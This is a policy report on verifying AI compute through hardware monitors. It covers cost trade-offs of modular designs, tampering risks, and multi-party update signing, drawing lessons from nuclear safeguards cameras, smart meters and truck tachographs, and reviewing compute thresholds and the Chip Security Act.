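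Retesting is probably the hardest cost to predict. If *q* were 30 instead of 15, then over four generations the modular system would lose its entire advantage. The interfaces also have to last. If the owner had to pay *B* again halfway through the 20 years because the industry had moved to a new connector, the modular system would cost 460.

Discounting also favors the fixed system, because the modular system costs more at the start and saves money later. At a 5% annual discount rate, the modular system's advantage over four generations shrinks from 60 to about 10. At 7%, the fixed system is slightly cheaper. These totals leave out security, which might justify paying more for either design.

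The formula favors modularity more strongly under Petrie and Aarne's staffing estimates. Suppose each new chip needed another 4 person-years of translation work with a modular design, while a fixed design meant redoing all 24 person-years. Over four generations, the fixed design would take 96 person-years and the modular one 36 plus retesting, so the modular design would take less work if retesting took under 15 person-years per generation. Both figures are early estimates for software that nobody has finished.

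### Targets for cost and installation time

Cankaya wants monitoring to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. At the average Hopper price of $25,000, a site's 100,000 chips would cost $2.5 billion, so those limits would be $250 million and $25 million. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that owners would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with strong political support. None of these percentages is based on a monitoring system whose cost has been worked out.

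A cost target should cover the life of the building. If the computing equipment in the example cost 10,000 units per generation, the fixed system would add 1% to that cost each time. The modular system would add 1.75% in the first generation but average 0.85% over four. A buyer who applied a 1% target only to the first purchase would reject the modular system, even though it meets the target over four generations.

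Cankaya aims for installation within weeks or months, using proven technology and existing supply chains. That leaves no time to develop a new connector and persuade every server maker to adopt it, so a quick retrofit would have to use interfaces that servers already have, such as optical network links. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, because the data centers being built between 2025 and 2030 might house AI development long afterward. In April 2025 they estimated two to four years, and only the low end of that range would meet the 2027 date.

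Drawing on a 2024 workshop of hardware security, machine learning and policy researchers, O'Gara and colleagues argue that monitoring mechanisms should be adaptable to many kinds of cluster because developers use different chips and network layouts. They add that hardware takes years to develop and nobody can predict which rules governments will want, so they recommend that researchers prepare tools that governments can later adapt or decline to use.

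This is a strong argument for flexible monitoring, though much of the flexibility can come from software. Cankaya wants verifiers to be able to change the rules they check without installing anything, which is possible if the original evidence is detailed enough. A new rule about which models a company may run might need only new checking software, but a faster network link would need a new tap whatever the rules were.

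### Attacks on parts and connections

Modular systems have more parts that someone could tamper with. According to Nvidia's hardware guide, a GB200 compute tray has one BMC module and four GPUs, so a site with 100,000 GPUs would have 25,000 BMC modules. If each module contained a monitor and a prover had altered 20 of them, enough to affect 80 GPUs, a random check of 300 modules would have only about a 21% chance of finding at least one altered module.

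A fixed system would need similar inspections at every refresh, since all of its devices would be new. The modular system's disadvantage is greater between refreshes, because a card that technicians can easily replace is also easy to swap for an altered one. Seals, cameras and a register of the cards would help, but they add to the cost of retesting and inspection.

The card's control over the server would also give the owner and a foreign government good reason to distrust each other's cards. Antmicro's *Modular open source FPGA+SoC DC-SCM 2.1 reference design* (2025) includes a slot for the memory that holds the main processor's startup code. A foreign government's card in that position might change the code, so the owner could reasonably refuse it.

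A separate monitor with no control over the server might suit both sides better. Petrie and Aarne note that NVL72 trays have eight slots for storage drives, some of which may be empty. A monitor in one of these slots might be able to read the GPU's memory directly. However, the data would pass through several other components, and a skilled attacker could falsify it on the way. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, Nvidia's confidential computing feature also blocked outside devices from reading GPU memory, so Nvidia might have to change the feature to give the monitor access.

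A prover can attack the connections between parts as well as the parts themselves. On a DC-SCM link, a programmable chip on the motherboard relays the sensor readings to the card. A prover who reprogrammed that chip could send false temperatures to a genuine card. False information in the motherboard's description file could also make the card configure itself incorrectly. Signing the file would prevent undetected changes, but it wouldn't prove that the sensor readings were accurate. The verifier would still need a separate measurement, such as the power entering the rack.

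A common interface also makes an attack more valuable, because the same method may work on servers from many makers. A government could practice on copies of the equipment, as it could with enclosures. But Cankaya notes that it would still have to defeat every layer of the real system undetected, and a single failure could expose it.

Petrie and Aarne suggest running the same check on three processors from different makers and accepting the majority result. An attacker would have to compromise two of them to control the outcome. Technicians could replace one processor at a time while the other two kept working. If those two disagreed, technicians would know that something was wrong but not which processor was at fault. An extra processor also gives a saboteur another way to disrupt the chip.

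### The risk of a system nobody can change

A fixed system avoids some of these attacks because an intruder can't install a malicious update, but nobody can install a repair either. Any constant yearly chance that someone will discover a serious flaw adds up over the life of a building. For illustration, a 5% chance each year would add up to 23% over five years and 64% over 20.

Keys and signature methods are particularly likely to need changing, because keys can be stolen and quantum computers could break the signature methods. Antmicro plans a new version of its management module with a Lattice chip that supports methods designed to resist quantum computers. The module is soldered to the card, so an operator would probably replace the whole card but could keep the motherboard and its processors. If the same security functions were built permanently into the motherboard, the operator might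 have to replace the motherboard too.

A part can be replaceable without being programmable. Designers could give a tap fixed circuits and put it in a standard socket. Correcting a flaw would then require a visit to the site, which inspectors from both sides could watch, and nobody could use a stolen signing key to change thousands of taps overnight. The visits would be slow and expensive, so this approach works best for simple devices that rarely need changes. Software that interprets a new chip's work will need changes much more often, and someone has to be able to approve them.

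### Who approves an update

On most devices, the manufacturer alone signs updates. A flexHEG could instead require signatures from several parties, under a *k* of *n* rule. In Petrie and Aarne's version, the device computes a hash of the new firmware and checks each signature against its list of *n* authorized signers. It ignores duplicate signatures and those from unknown signers, and accepts the update only if at least *k* signatures are valid.

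Choosing *k* involves a trade-off between the risk of abuse and the risk of paralysis. The table assumes five signers, each with an independent 10% chance of becoming permanently unavailable during the system's life, perhaps by losing a key or leaving the agreement.

| Signatures required | Signers who could force an update | Refusals that block an update | Chance that enough signers remain |
|---|---|---|---|
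| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 99% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 92% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 59% |

Requiring all five signatures gives every party a veto, but it lets any one of them block an urgent security repair. Requiring three is more practical, but three close allies among the signers could impose an update on the other two. Rival blocs would probably want a rule that required at least one signature from each side. Petrie and Aarne's design allows more complicated rules than a simple count.

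Different changes can also require different numbers of signatures. Replacing the whole system might require a large majority, while adjusting a number within an agreed range might need fewer signatures. Updates can also change the list of signers, so that lost keys can be replaced, but a majority could use this to remove its opponents. Changing the list should therefore be at least as hard as making any other update.

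Petrie and Aarne point out that a signature proves a party approved an update, but proving that a party didn't sign something is much harder. That would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that held the party's private key. A group with enough keys could secretly sign a special version for one site. Devices could guard against this by accepting only updates that appeared in a public log, where every government could examine them.

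Owners may not install an approved update. If the device only reports on past work, this may not matter, because each report shows which version produced it and a verifier can refuse reports from old versions. If the device has to enforce new rules, Petrie and Aarne would use expiring licenses that specify a minimum version. A chip with older firmware would stop working once it received such a license or its current one ran out.

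With three-month licenses, an owner could delay an update for up to three months. Shorter licenses would reduce the delay but require more frequent deliveries. Petrie and Aarne suggest sending the licenses through a data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction, so that a site could receive them without risking a leak of its secrets through that link.

Owners might still fear that the signers would one day impose unbearable rules or shut down their chips. One protection is a fallback version that nobody can revoke and that lets a chip keep running at reduced speed. If the fallback is too generous, owners can use it to escape later rules, and if it is too restrictive, it gives them little protection. The fallback would also bring back the main danger of a fixed system, because the signers couldn't repair a security flaw in it without the owner's cooperation.

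## How nuclear safeguards, electricity meters and truck recorders renewed their equipment

No AI data center has yet replaced its hardware under international monitoring, so evidence on renewing monitoring equipment must come from other fields. Nuclear inspectors, British energy suppliers and European truck operators have all had to replace monitoring devices while the reactors, homes and trucks stayed in use. The nuclear camera and truck recorder programs ran late. The meter program has until 2033, and one of its early problems was a lack of funding for some home visits.

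### Cameras at nuclear sites

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. It calls its inspections, records and instruments "safeguards." According to the IAEA, refueling a reactor can take weeks, so cameras record the work in place of an inspector. The recordings prevent gaps in the agency's knowledge between visits.

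The agency has had to replace these cameras at least twice. It began developing digital systems in the early 1990s because spare parts and manufacturer support for its analog ones were getting hard to find, according to *Lessons Learned in Testing of Safeguards Equipment* by Pepper, Farnitano and colleagues. It approved the digital cameras in July 1998 and spent about $2.5 million a year on them from 1999 to 2001.

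Some of the new cameras soon began changing the dates on their images and losing their settings. A firmware update in December 1999 didn't fix the fault. Neutron radiation was the likely cause, since a laboratory reproduced all the symptoms in August 2000 by bombarding a camera with neutrons. The IAEA hadn't mentioned radiation in its specifications, so the designer hadn't protected the circuits against it, and the agency had then installed cameras in places with high neutron levels. The U.S. program that supports IAEA equipment spent more than $500,000 on finding and correcting the problem, in addition to paying for independent tests. A data center monitor could fail in a similar way if engineers tested it in an air-cooled hall and operators placed it beside liquid-cooled racks drawing ten times the power at the next refresh.

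The digital cameras, built around a module called the DCM-14, also became outdated. The IAEA first fielded their replacement, the Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS), in 2010, using technology from around 2007. Hadfi (2014), in *Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS)*, expected the agency to replace more than 1,200 cameras within four to five years. In 2015, the agency was aiming to finish by 2019.

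The work took much longer. At the end of 2016, the IAEA had installed 597 of the new cameras and was operating 1,436 cameras of all kinds, according to *Nuclear Verification*, a chapter in its annual report. Two years later, 881 of its 1,563 cameras, or about 56%, were new. Technicians were installing about 140 a year, when Hadfi's schedule had required at least 240. At the end of 2022, the IAEA described the change as more than 90% complete. The pandemic had restricted technicians' travel by then, but the program was already far behind when the pandemic began. Old wiring and fittings at the facilities may also have slowed the work. Hadfi wrote that they posed many challenges, although reusing them saved money.

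The design was nearly due for replacement by the time the last cameras were being installed. *Beyond the Next Generation Surveillance System* (Finker, Moeslinger and Rocchi, 2016) predicted that the technology would become obsolete from 2025 and called for a successor that would work for at least ten years after installation. Researchers at two U.S. national laboratories surveyed possible technologies for that successor in 2020. *Designing A Dynamic, Versatile Safeguards Surveillance Fleet With Modern Technology Advancements* (Moore, Jenkins and colleagues) notes that keeping a fleet modern is hard when design, installation and training take years. A verifier of AI hardware would have the same problem with less time, so it should probably start designing the next monitor while it is still installing the current one.

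### How the IAEA kept its records continuous

For much of this period, the IAEA used two generations of camera at once. Sandia National Laboratories' *The NGSS, an Overview and Discussion* (2012) describes an interface unit that collects images from the new cameras and also works with the older DCM-14. Technicians could therefore install the unit before replacing every old camera.

Each new camera saves its images on a memory card, and other devices in the equipment cabinet keep copies. Batteries keep the system running if the facility's power fails. In *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2020), the IAEA reports that its surveillance systems were available more than 99% of the time and attributes this to duplicate parts, modular design and preventive maintenance.

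Inspectors also need software that can read recordings from both generations. For more than two decades, they had used one program, originally written for the DCM-14. Its replacement plays synchronized video from old and new cameras, according to Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues (2021), in *Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)*. An inspector can follow an object from an old camera's view into a new one's without changing programs. AI monitoring would need similar software for several years after each refresh, because a verifier may have to compare a new tap's hashes or a new meter's readings with those from the equipment it replaced.

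The inspectorate also issues the cameras' digital certificates itself, so it doesn't rely on the manufacturer to confirm which cameras are genuine. A verifier could do the same for the taps, meters and cameras it brings to a data center, even if chip makers still issued the certificates for their own chips.

The oldest design in the system, a copper and brass seal for closing containers, was also one of the simplest. Inspectors had used it since the 1960s, and the agency began replacing it only in 2022. The new seal is made of aluminum and polycarbonate and still has no battery. Its main advantage is that inspectors can check it on site instead of sending it back to headquarters. A device with no electronics can outlast several generations of camera, which is encouraging for parts such as optical splitters and mechanical seals.

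Even a system that changes slowly needs constant work. In mid-2022, the IAEA had nearly 55,000 pieces of safeguards equipment, software and other assets, which had cost over €245 million. Installing and maintaining equipment at facilities took 1,921 days of work in a year, or about nine people working full time, plus their travel. Repairing sealed AI servers at a single site with 100,000 chips would take about 40 full-time inspectors, according to the estimate given earlier.

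### Safeguards by design

The IAEA wants designers to plan for its equipment before anyone builds a facility. Its *Safeguards by Design* describes this as a voluntary practice of building safeguards into a system instead of adding them around it later. For a camera, a designer can reserve a place with a clear view, a reliable power supply, a cable route and space for the recording cabinet. These provisions matter most in cramped facilities such as very small reactors, which may have no room for more wiring or sensors once finished.

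The IAEA notes that early planning can also leave room for instruments that don't exist yet. Hadfi reports that the agency worked with operators of plants under construction on infrastructure needs for the next half century. If each camera design lasts 10 to 15 years, the same cable routes might serve three to five generations of cameras. The agency applied this approach in Finland, where it agreed with the European Commission on a plan for equipment infrastructure at a plant that will package spent fuel for burial.

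Mayhew (2024), in *Safeguards by Design and Advanced Reactors*, writes that the IAEA can't enforce the guidance and depends on industry to carry it out, and that how to apply it to particular types of facility is poorly understood. Data center builders have even less reason to act, because there is no treaty and so no inspectorate to tell them what it needs. A government that wanted provisions such as accessible power feeds and empty cable routes would probably have to require them in building permits or pay for them.

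### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The nuclear case is good evidence that a building's wiring can serve several generations of instruments, and that two generations can share one record. It is much weaker evidence about how quickly instruments can be replaced. If a verifier put one sensor on each 72-chip rack at a site with 100,000 chips, it would need about 1,400 sensors, roughly as many as all the IAEA's cameras. The agency took more than 12 years to replace most of its cameras, but a data center might replace all its racks in a few months. The sensors would at least be at one site, while the cameras are spread across 238 facilities in 35 countries.

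Nuclear cameras also monitor things that are easier to track than computing hardware. The test conditions Pepper and colleagues list include a one-month refueling shutdown every 18 months. Fuel assemblies are large and radioactive, and a storage pond can look much the same for decades, whereas a hardware refresh may rearrange a whole data hall.

Monitoring equipment can be lost when an operator stops cooperating, as happened in Iran. After the 2015 nuclear deal, the IAEA installed extra monitoring equipment there. In June 2021 an incident at a centrifuge workshop in Karaj damaged some of it and destroyed data, according to the IAEA (2022). Iran allowed replacement cameras, but these could not recover the lost data. In June 2022 Iran decided to remove all the equipment installed under the deal. Spare parts and modular designs protect against breakdowns and obsolescence, but the cameras, like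 the START monitors at missile plant gates, could stay only as long as the host government allowed.

Secrecy is also easier to manage for a camera pointed at a fuel pond than for a device that records an AI company's network traffic. The new IAEA cameras encrypt their images, and states and other inspectorates can receive data from the same system. That arrangement could suit cameras in a data center, but it doesn't solve the harder problem of checking what the chips compute without revealing the model.

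### Electricity meters with replaceable communications

A smart electricity meter measures a household's consumption and automatically sends the readings to the energy supplier. In Great Britain's second-generation system, a separate box beside the meter, called a communications hub, sends the readings through a national network run by the Data Communications Company (DCC). In first-generation meters, the hub and the meter are a single unit.

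The difference became important in December 2021, when mobile operators confirmed that they would close their 2G and 3G networks by 2033. Most second-generation systems in the DCC's Central and South regions use those networks, according to *4G Communications Hub only exchange site visits* (2026) from the energy regulator Ofgem. Each of these systems needs a new 4G hub but can keep its meter, whereas a first-generation household needs a new meter. DCC's *Do smart meters use 3G?* says that any first-generation meters still in use must be replaced before 2033, though suppliers are already replacing many that have reached the end of their lives.

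The best available count comes from Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which estimated in 2023 that about 7 million hubs would stop working when the old networks closed, according to ISPreview's *7 million UK smart meters at risk of connectivity loss* (2023). Replacing them evenly over the ten years to the end of 2033 would require technicians to visit about 1,900 homes a day, though changing a hub is quicker than installing a meter.

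The government estimated the cost at about £2 per household, which ISPreview found unrealistically low. A single £2 charge on Britain's roughly 28 million households would raise £56 million, or £8 for each hub. That seems too little for a new device and a home visit, so the figure may cover only part of the work or be an annual charge. The committee warned that the costs could be very significant and that customers would ultimately pay them.

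Policymakers had to decide separately who would pay for replacing the hubs. Ofgem describes a funding gap for visits that replace only the hub. In February 2024, the energy department confirmed that the DCC would fund these visits centrally. Suppliers will receive a standard amount for each successful visit, and Ofgem has been working on how to calculate it. Households pay indirectly, through their bills. Octopus Energy's *Comms hub replacements* tells customers that there is no extra charge for the new hub because everyone's bills cover the cost of maintaining meters.

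Stopgaps have also been hard to remove. Under a temporary arrangement, some suppliers fitted homes in the North with 2G hubs intended for other regions. Responding to a consultation on whether to extend the arrangement again, the consumer charity Citizens Advice cited Ofgem's figure of about 46,000 affected customers, 16,000 of them on prepayment. Interim monitoring standards for AI chips could also linger if owners and regulators kept postponing the permanent version.

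### What the hub can teach designers of AI monitors

Britain uses both meter designs, which allows a nearly direct comparison. The measuring part can survive a change of network only if engineers separated it from the communications equipment. Even then, someone has to visit to replace the communications hub. In the previous section's cost model, the cost of the visit recurs with every generation and could easily exceed the price of the part. Designers of AI monitors could therefore save more by making a part quick to exchange and inspect than by making it cheap.

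The meter also keeps its own running total, so a hub failure delays the readings but doesn't erase the record of consumption. AI monitors could likewise store usage counts in a part that stays in place when a failed network card or radio is replaced. ISPreview reports that the DCC's agreement with Vodafone for the new 4G service runs for 15 years from 2023. A replacement hub installed just before the 2033 deadline would therefore have only about five years of contracted service, unless the DCC extended the agreement.

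But an electricity meter's readings will mean the same thing in 2040, whereas an AI verifier has to reinterpret its readings each time the hardware is replaced. The part of an AI monitor that interprets measurements may therefore become outdated sooner than the part that sends them.

The mobile operators also gave about 12 years' notice, long enough for two generations of servers if each is used for six years. Most households want the hub to work because without a signal they lose automatic readings and some cheaper tariffs, whereas a developer hiding a training run would want the signal to fail. Half-hourly electricity readings can reveal when people are at home, but a household already shares its consumption with its supplier for billing. An AI company has no similar reason to show a rival government its prompts or model.

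### Mandatory retrofits in European trucks

A tachograph records a truck's speed and distance and its driver's hours of work and rest, so that inspectors can enforce the limits on driving time. Truck companies have a financial motive to break those limits, so tachographs resemble AI monitoring more than household meters do.

The European Union made many owners replace recorders that still worked. The European Commission's *Retrofit of smart tachograph v2 in vehicles operating in a Member State* traces this duty to a 2020 regulation, which covers vehicles working outside the member state where they are registered. According to *Smart Tachograph 2*, from the British haulage association RHA, the newer device records border crossings automatically, lets officials read data from the roadside, and is better protected against tampering. The table gives the main deadlines, the first three from the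 RHA and the last from Ireland's Road Safety Authority.

| Deadline | Vehicles that need the new device |
|---|---|
| August 21, 2023 | Newly registered heavy vehicles |
| December 31, 2024 | Vehicles on international work with analog or older digital recorders |
| August 18, 2025 | Vehicles on international work with the first version of the smart tachograph |
| July 1, 2026 | Vans over 2.5 tonnes carrying goods between the EU and the UK, with some exemptions |

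Owners began installing the first version of the smart tachograph in mid-2019, about a year before the EU adopted the rule requiring its replacement. They had to replace the oldest of these recorders after about six years, and one installed in mid-2023 might last only two. The RHA notes that the retrofit period matched the regular tachograph inspection cycle, so owners could have the recorder replaced at a scheduled inspection. AI monitors could likewise be replaced during a planned hardware refresh.

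Vehicles that never leave their own country don't need the retrofit, according to the Road Safety Authority's *Smart Tachograph 2*. Trucks crossing Northern Ireland between two points in the Republic of Ireland, without loading or unloading, were exempt until June 30, 2026. Owners usually have to pay for the retrofit themselves, whereas British hubs are centrally funded. The Road Safety Authority's *Smart Tachograph 2 (LCVs)* calls the price of buying and fitting the device a commercial matter.

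Supply problems began with the first deadline. *EU – Grace Period for Smart Tacho II Proposed* (Scotting, 2023) reports that the Commission proposed letting vehicles registered in the last months of 2023 wait until August 2025 for the new device. Because of a backlog, the Commission recommended in December 2024 that countries not penalize missing retrofits in January and February 2025. *Two months grace period for tachograph retrofitting* (Busworld, 2024) says that officials would use those two months to remind operators of the rule.

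The evidence on compliance comes mainly from the industry itself. Before the August 2025 deadline, the IRU, which represents road transport operators, said a "large majority" of them had made the change on time. In Fleet.ie's *EU road transport ready for smart tacho deadline (G2V2)*, the group blamed the earlier delays on device supply, workshop problems and technical faults. The IRU had campaigned for the grace periods, so it had a reason to present them as successful. Results from roadside checks would be better evidence.

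### Why a truck is easier to monitor than a data center

The tachograph program does show that a government can require owners to retrofit working equipment, even when many of them would rather not. It also gives a rough idea of how long a retrofit program can take. About five years passed between the regulation and the August 2025 deadline, which is the full life of an AI chip in the coverage model used earlier. This strengthens the case for designing retrofits to fit later generations of chips. Governments would also need to ensure there were enough parts and trained installers before the deadline, instead of granting extensions after it.

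The order of the EU's deadlines wouldn't suit AI chips either. The EU replaced the oldest recorders before the first smart ones, which makes sense when old devices keep the weakest records. A chip regulator should probably start with the newest unmonitored chips, because they have the most computing capacity and the longest working lives ahead of them. Exempting equipment that stays in one country would be even worse, because most data center chips never cross a border once they are in use. The rule would exempt almost everything a treaty was meant to cover.

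Enforcement is the largest difference. A truck uses public roads, where officials can read some of its data by radio as it passes. The Road Safety Authority describes this reading only as a way to choose vehicles for closer inspection, and a remote location check could serve the same purpose for AI chips. But while an official can order a suspicious truck to stop, a foreign inspector can't shut down a data center and may not even be able to enter it if the host government refuses.

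Tachograph data are also less sensitive. A competitor may be interested in driving times and border crossings but couldn't use them to copy the company's trucks, so an honest truck operator has less reason than an honest AI company to resist an inspection.

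## Legal definitions and reporting duties that outlast a chip model

Before a government can require anyone to install a monitor or file a report, it has to define in law which hardware the duty covers, and that definition can expire while the hardware is still in use. A chip installed in 2023 could easily outlast two recent American measures. Executive Order 14110, which set reporting duties for large AI clusters in the United States, lasted 15 months, from October 2023 to January 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended American chip controls to countries around the world, but no one ever enforced it, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it that November. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that a program for approving trusted data centers ended with it.

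### How a rule identifies the hardware it covers

The simplest method is to list products by name. Anyone can check whether an H100 is on the list, but the list doesn't cover a new model until an official adds it. Suppose a regulator had listed every Nvidia data center chip on sale in September 2024, just before Blackwell began shipping. A year later, by Epoch AI's estimates, the list would have missed 54% of the computing capacity Nvidia had sold since 2022. A maker can also avoid the list by giving an old design a new name.

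A limit on chip performance covers new models automatically. American export controls use total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 can do about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or half as many 16-bit ones, so its TPP is about 15,800 either way. Makers therefore can't lower the figure by quoting a different number format. They can still design a chip that falls just under the limit, and buyers can compensate by using more chips. Ansari notes that the controls rely on officials being able to stop buyers from combining weaker chips, but do nothing to make that possible.

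Counting the capacity of a whole cluster avoids that problem, but a fixed threshold covers smaller and smaller sites as chips become more efficient. Executive Order 14110 applied to clusters with more than 10²⁰ operations per second and fast internal networking. With 8-bit arithmetic, that took about 50,500 H100s, which need 73 megawatts with their supporting equipment. About 20,000 GB200s reach the same speed on 42 megawatts. If speed per watt kept improving by a third each year, a site with 13 megawatts of computing equipment would exceed the threshold six years after the H100.

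A rule can also be based on the number of operations used to train a model, whatever the hardware. Replacing the chips doesn't change what such a rule covers, although it makes each training run faster and cheaper. The weakness of these rules is the evidence behind the count. Ansari points out that the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on developers' self-reported figures, and none has set up an independent technical way to check them.

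### The American and European thresholds

The table expresses the main thresholds in terms of two generations of Nvidia chips. The conversions use each chip's peak 8-bit speed, and the last row assumes that training achieves 40% of that peak.

| Rule | Threshold | In H100s | In GB200s | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. export controls, single chips | TPP of 4,800 (main limit set in October 2023) | One chip has 15,800 | One chip has 40,100 | In force, with later amendments |
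| U.S. export controls, remote access | Total TPP of 12 million | About 760 chips | About 300 chips | In force since November 19, 2026 |
| Executive Order 14110, clusters | 10²⁰ operations per second | 50,500 chips | 20,000 chips | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, models | 10²⁵ operations in training | 3.5 million chip-hours | 1.4 million chip-hours | In force; amendable |

These numbers differ so much because they serve different purposes. The remote-access rule limits how much computing power foreign data centers can supply to companies from China and other restricted countries without a license. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the limit equals about 750 H100s or H200s, close to the figure in the table. The revoked order's cluster threshold was nearly 70 times higher.

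A limit on capacity also does little to restrict how much computing someone can do over time. A company that rented exactly 12 million TPP and used it at 40% of peak speed would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 190 days. A regulator concerned with finished models would have to track how long the chips run as well as how many there are.

A model above the EU threshold is presumed to have "high impact capabilities," and its developer takes on extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. Article 51(3) of the Act allows the threshold to be updated, but Ansari notes that it contains no automatic formula. Researchers have recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it regularly. Ansari also reports that the compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a tenfold increase in the threshold would offset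 only about 20 months of growth.

A rule aimed at the few most advanced developers needs a threshold that rises with the frontier, but a rule aimed at a fixed level of danger may need one that falls as algorithms improve.

Agencies can change numerical thresholds much faster than legislatures can. BIS released its remote-access rule on November 16, 2026, and put it into force three days later, before public comments were due. That speed helps when a new chip makes a threshold obsolete, but another administration could undo the change just as quickly. Thresholds would be more durable if the legislature set their purpose and unit in law and an agency reviewed the number on a set schedule. If the agency missed a review, the old number would stay in force.

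Operators should also keep raw data, such as chip models, counts and hours of use, so that officials can check old records against a new threshold. A report that says only that a site was "below the threshold" becomes useless once the threshold changes.

### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

The Chip Security Act would require a way of checking that advanced AI chips sold abroad have not gone to prohibited destinations. It was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the bill in the House in May 2025, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy (*Chip Security Act*).

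Supporters then sought to attach it to the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites unnamed people who said that House and Senate leaders had approved this. Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed on December 3. Congress had not yet released or passed the final package, but it has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

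Eastland's sources described the changes to the Act as minimal. Huizenga (2026) offered the most detailed recent version in June as an amendment to the House defense bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*), and the final law may differ from it.

The Act's definition of a covered chip has become more flexible since 2025. The May 2025 version, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP, relied on a list of export control categories. The June 2026 version adds "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items" and directs the Secretary of Commerce to update the definition routinely. BIS defines the main categories by performance, so the Act would cover Blackwell's successor without having to name it.

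The updating duty is limited because its stated aim is to exclude products not designed or marketed for data centers. A maker might therefore influence whether the Act covers a chip by changing how it markets the chip. The June version also excludes ordinary processors and chips that mainly route network traffic.

Commerce could choose among several ways to check on a chip, and could require different ones in different regions:

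- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic statements from a U.S.-headquartered company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips;
- location checks that time a chip's replies to a trusted server;
- other methods that give Commerce "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

The bill's "attestations" are promises made by people at the company, not reports signed by chips. They are still the only listed option that explicitly covers a chip's repair and disposal. The U.S. company must certify that it continuously controls both, and must do the repairs itself or supervise them directly. An audit or a location check could leave a gap whenever a chip went to a workshop.

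Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so an owner could prepare for them. Commerce could fix this in its regulations by requiring some unannounced inspections.

The June version doesn't direct Commerce to require off-switches, geofencing, or location checks that need physical changes to the chip. It also doesn't direct Commerce to apply the rules to chips in the United States, where most of the recent AI compute has ended up. The Act could therefore support export controls, but it would leave out most of the hardware that a treaty would have to cover.

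### How the Act would be updated

The table gives the June version's deadlines and what they would mean if the Act became law in December 2026.

| Step | Deadline | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on suitable methods | 210 days after enactment | July 2027 |
| Proposed regulations | 270 days | September 2027 |
| Final rule and first requirements | 1 year | December 2027 |
| First review of stronger methods | 2 years | December 2028 |
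| Last scheduled annual review | 5 years | December 2031 |
| Requirement based on the last review | 2 years after that review | December 2033 |

The first requirements must use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law. Chip makers therefore don't have to invent anything to comply, but the first rule is tied to the technology of 2026. Stronger requirements would have to wait for the reviews. Rehman calculates that improved methods might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment, enough time for two or more new generations of chip.

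The reviews suit changing hardware because Commerce would have to examine how easily someone could tamper with each monitoring method, what it would cost to defeat the method at scale, and whether the method introduced new security weaknesses. But the schedule ends after five years, so a chip exported in 2031 could run until 2036 or later without another compulsory review of the method used to monitor it. Repeating the review for as long as covered chips remained in use would prevent this.

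The Secretary could also waive any of the requirements, but only after finding that the security mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security interests, and that existing export control powers haven't solved the problems caused by foreign chips outside these rules. Congress would get at least 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification, but the administration would make the findings itself. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer in 2025 that location checks make sense only while the U.S. government wants to restrict China's access to chips. If that policy changed, the monitoring might end even though the Act would remain in force.

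### Chips already sold

The June version applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it to another country or transfers it within a foreign country. An in-country transfer means a change of user or use, so a resale from one Malaysian company to another would count. An August 2025 version published by the House Rules Committee (2025) also required a security mechanism before any of these transactions.

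A chip already delivered to its buyer would not need a mechanism while it stayed with the same owner for the same use. The system would cover these chips gradually, as owners sold or moved them. That could take years, and a chip that never moved might never be covered.

Because the Act accepts audits and inventories, an older chip that can't run a location check could still comply when it changed hands. The June version would also let Commerce verify the ownership and location of any covered chip that "has been exported," which could include chips sold before the Act. Commerce may also record each chip's location and user, but doesn't have to. Rehman argues that this record should be compulsory because it would help verify a future treaty.

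### What the sponsors and chip makers argue

The sponsors mainly argue that export controls are of little use if nobody checks where chips go after the sale. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast says the government needs confidence that exported chips don't reach the Chinese military. Huizenga presents the bill as a way to spread existing good security practices. Asianet Newsable links the bill to an earlier congressional report that concluded DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had used restricted Nvidia chips.

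The chip industry disputes whether the technology is ready. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), John Neuffer, chief executive of the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), opposes "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and warns that rushed security features could damage trust in American chips. In a joint letter, CCIA, the SIA and other industry associations asked lawmakers to have engineers evaluate the options with NIST, the U.S. standards agency, before imposing any requirement.

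The feasibility objection looks weak against the June version, which accepts inventories and doesn't direct Commerce to demand new hardware for location checks. Even a House Rules Committee draft from July 2025 listed audits and company certifications. Nvidia has also decided to require its tracking software at some foreign cloud companies, which suggests that basic checks are possible. According to Infobae, co-sponsor Bill Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could comply, but nothing was in writing and Nvidia hasn't confirmed it. None of this shows that the checks would resist a determined smuggler, so the request for independent testing is reasonable. Engineers would have some time for it in the year before the final rule.

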